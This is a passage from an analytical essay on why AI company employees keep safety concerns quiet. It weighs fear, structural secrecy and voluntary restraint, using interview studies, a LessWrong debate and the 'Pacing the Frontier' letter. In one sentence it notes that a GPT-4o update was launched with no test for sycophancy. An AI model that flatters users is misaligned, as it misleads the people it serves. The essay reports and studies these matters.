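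Malone-Gawu's participants gave a similar account in 2025. They said they had to justify fairness work against deadlines, budgets and performance metrics, and they described their companies' ethical standards as fragmented and unevenly applied. Many wanted regulation, because without it each team or company could define fairness for itself. But Malone-Gawu stated at the outset that institutions favour efficiency over fairness, so agreement from nine people is weak evidence for that view.

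The studies agree about incentives, but they share a bias. People whose job is to raise objections notice when others ignore them, while a product manager might remember the same meeting as a sensible decision. Ali and colleagues included four machine learning workers from outside responsible AI to get some of that other perspective. They also cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented, but that figure doesn't show whether the recommendations were good.

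Ali and colleagues also explain why people who raise concerns can put themselves at risk. Ethics staff without formal authority have to persuade colleagues one at a time, relying on their own relationships and reputation. A product manager who resents the delay will resent the person who raised the concern, whereas a mandatory check would apply to everyone. The researchers found that people from marginalised backgrounds, whom the field claims to protect, suffered most.

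Four of the 25 participants refused to be recorded because they thought a recording could identify them and endanger their position, so the interviewer took notes instead. Of the more than 150 people she contacted, many declined to take part, citing non-disclosure agreements, advice from company lawyers about intellectual property, or concerns about privacy. Others declined without giving a reason.

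The interviews are good evidence that these pressures exist and of how they work, but poor evidence of how many engineers experience them. Most of the people contacted did not take part, so it is impossible to say how common the fear is. Even if all 25 participants had felt at risk, the share among the 150 people contacted could be anywhere from 17%, if nobody else did, to 100%. The interviews could understate the fear because people under the strictest contracts are the least likely to talk, or overstate it because people with a grievance may be the most eager to talk.

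### Structural secrecy

Fear explains silence only among people who know something they could reveal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described another reason for silence, structural secrecy, in her study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after lift-off in January 1986. In a large organisation, specialists understand their own part of the work, and each level of management passes a shorter summary to the level above. People can therefore miss a danger even when nobody is hiding it and the facts are available within the organisation.

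Model updates are prone to this because their parts can interact. An update that combines n changes has this many pairs of changes:

n(n − 1)/2

Suppose an update has 12 changes, and four teams make three each and test only their own. The 12 changes form 66 pairs, but each team can study only three, so together they cover 12 and leave 54 untested. An employee who says nothing about a bad interaction among those 54 is not suppressing a result, because nobody has tested that pair. Testing the finished update can reveal the problem, but only if someone has written a test for the affected behaviour. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it launched the GPT-4o update.

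Several findings from the interviews fit structural secrecy better than fear. Ali and colleagues found that companies reorganised their teams so often that ethics staff lost touch with the people who knew about earlier decisions. Companies lose knowledge this way even if everyone is willing to speak up. Rismani and colleagues found that risk assessment processes were disjointed and inconsistent, so someone who looked at one assessment would not necessarily learn about the others.

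Rismani and colleagues asked AI practitioners about two safety engineering methods. In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, engineers list what each part of a system does, how it could fail and what would happen if it did. In System Theoretic Process Analysis, they map who or what controls each part and what information the controller gets back, then look for unsafe actions, including ones that come too late. The second method suits the GPT-4o update better because engineers who use it look at how the parts affect one another. The practitioners thought both methods could provide useful structure, but the researchers found the methods would be hard to fit into such a fast-moving industry.

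Fear better explains why the four people refused to be recorded, since they had something to say and worried about who would hear it. The non-disclosure agreements are harder to classify. A person who signed one may decline an interview because they fear a lawsuit or because they want to keep their promise.

A promise of anonymity should have different effects under the two explanations. If employees are afraid, it should lead them to share facts they already know. But if the knowledge is scattered, it will do little, and people from different teams will have to compare what they know. METR's investigators did something like this when they talked with OpenAI's researchers about the Hugging Face attack.

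Fear can also make structural secrecy worse. After a leak, a company may let fewer people see its documents. An employee who later worries about a model will then have more trouble finding out whether the worry is justified.

### The case for voluntary restraint

Some people who know enough to speak choose not to. Bagiński and Buteau argued in the LessWrong post *Safety researchers should take a public stance* that many people who join AI companies to make the technology safer believe the race between those companies could end in human extinction. They wanted researchers who hold this view to say so publicly and to support a ban on artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

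A Google DeepMind researcher whom other participants call Neel gave the fullest reply in the discussion of the post. He is very probably Nanda, who once signed a secret non-disparagement agreement with Anthropic and now leads DeepMind's team for mechanistic interpretability, the study of the calculations inside models. He first argued that a public call for a ban would either go unnoticed or annoy the people inside the company whose decisions he hoped to change. It might also lead senior managers to see safety researchers in general as troublemakers. He thought a researcher could make the same case at less risk in a memo or a busy internal channel.

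His second argument was that a journalist can turn one vivid remark into a headline about what a safety researcher at a named company believes. He expected large companies to let only employees they trusted to be careful give interviews, and said that communications departments often want the right to edit a podcast. He thought an employee who caused trouble would probably lose that permission rather than their job, though someone who kept giving interviews against instructions might be fired.

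He also disagreed with the proposal. He doubted that governments would adopt a ban or carry it out well, and did not think making advanced AI safe was so hard that every other plan would fail. Another participant preferred a later pause, when researchers would have better evidence of misbehaviour and AI systems that could help study it. An OpenAI employee opposed any ban on general AI, partly because it would deprive people of the benefits, but said he would support one on dangerous superintelligence. These people's silence did not mean that they secretly agreed with the proposal.

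The main objection was that careful silence can mislead. If a researcher cheerfully discusses technical work on a podcast and never mentions believing that the race is reckless, listeners may conclude that the experts have matters under control. The DeepMind researcher agreed that this was a real drawback but thought it was worth accepting. He also thought audiences should assume that anyone representing a large company is not fully speaking their mind. This is sensible advice, but audiences who follow it can learn little from what such a person says.

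The DeepMind researcher expected policymakers to see a divided field whatever he did, since well-known scientists had already issued warnings and others had rejected them. His chief critic replied that elected officials notice when people inside the companies don't ask for a halt, and take this as a sign that the danger isn't serious. If the critic is right, researchers who each stay quiet because they think speaking up alone won't matter can together create the impression that nobody inside is alarmed.

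Another participant, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, remembered a vague fear of talking publicly. It was stronger at OpenAI, though in hindsight there was often nothing specific to be afraid of. Even during a period when they hardly minded whether they stayed at OpenAI, they feared angering people enough to lose the job. Restraint and fear can therefore be hard to tell apart, even for the person concerned. By contrast, an Anthropic employee who supported a moratorium of several decades regularly said so inside the company with few social consequences, but did not expect the same elsewhere.

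The people Ali and colleagues interviewed had friendly coworkers but little authority, so being well received inside a company doesn't show that a researcher can change its decisions. Someone who stays quiet in public to protect their influence should be able to point to decisions it has changed. An engineer who can get a bad reward signal removed before launch may do more good that way than by describing it publicly afterwards, but this reason for staying quiet is weaker for an engineer who has repeatedly lost the same argument.

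### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". In it, they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). The statement was brief and did not call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

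SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison (2026) later gave the number as 1,324. A GitHub user's copy of the first day's list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), gives the breakdown:

| First-day signatories | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
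| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Other companies | 18 | 2% |
| Signed by name, all companies | 867 | 76% |
| Signed anonymously, all companies | 267 | 24% |

Several things made this letter unusually safe to sign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, so junior employees who signed were agreeing with senior leaders. The next day Sam Altman said that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter disclosed no secrets and accused no employer. Its request also suited the companies, because none of them thought it could slow down alone without falling behind.

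Signing with many others also lowers each person's risk. If a company were willing to dismiss three people over a letter, one of 330 signatories picked at random would face a risk of under 1%, while someone who wrote alone would be the obvious target. But the first people to sign have to do so before others have joined. Suppose 100 employees all agree with a letter, and the first will sign alone, the second once one person has signed, the third once two have, and so on. All 100 will sign. If the second employee instead waits for two signatures, only the first will sign, although everyone still agrees with the letter. Organisers can avoid this by collecting names privately and publishing them together. A signature from a chief executive also reassures the most cautious people.

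Employees of Google and OpenAI were more cautious about an earlier letter. In February 2026 more than 450 of them signed it in solidarity with Anthropic, which the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was threatening to label a "supply chain risk". Engadget reported that about half signed anonymously, and that the organisers had verified all of them as current employees. The letter was riskier to sign than one their own executives had signed, because it supported a competitor in a dispute with the government.

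However, nearly half of the July signatories worked at Anthropic, whose staff did not sign the February letter. If the 521 people from Google and OpenAI who signed in July had again split evenly between named and anonymous, about 260 of them would have been anonymous. That would leave only about seven anonymous signatures among the other 613 people. It is more likely that staff at Google and OpenAI had become more willing to give their names, although the list's totals don't prove it.

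The wording also affected how many people signed. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz wrote that he would have said more about the risk of extinction, but thought the letter struck about the best balance possible between its content and who would sign it. In the LessWrong discussion, the DeepMind researcher had said he would be shocked if more than 50 employees of AI companies publicly asked for everyone, themselves included, to be shut down. The July letter doesn't contradict his prediction, because it asked for much less. Nanda signed it, which is consistent with his view that staff should use their credibility to support proposals that governments might adopt. By contrast, only 13 people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which demanded concessions from the employers themselves.

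Even someone speaking alone can sometimes give a general warning safely. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported a departing colleague and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted his post and another in which OpenAI's chief scientist called racing ahead at all costs "absurd". Both men were senior, and their employers had already said similar things, so a junior engineer at a less sympathetic company could not safely assume the same freedom.

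Specific disclosures lack most of this protection, because the details that make them believable also help identify their author. At a hypothetical company with 3,000 technical staff, any of them could think that AI is moving too fast, but perhaps only 40 have seen the result of a particular safety test. If a disclosure mentions that result, a remark from a meeting that ten of those 40 attended, and a draft that only three of the ten received, the company has three suspects.

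A joint letter wouldn't protect those three people, because too few others know what they know and could sign it. The division of labour keeps most employees from seeing a tradeoff, which leaves the few who do see it exposed. The public learned from the July list that 330 people at OpenAI wanted a way to slow AI down, but not how much readable reasoning the company was giving up in Astra, the model it released five weeks later.
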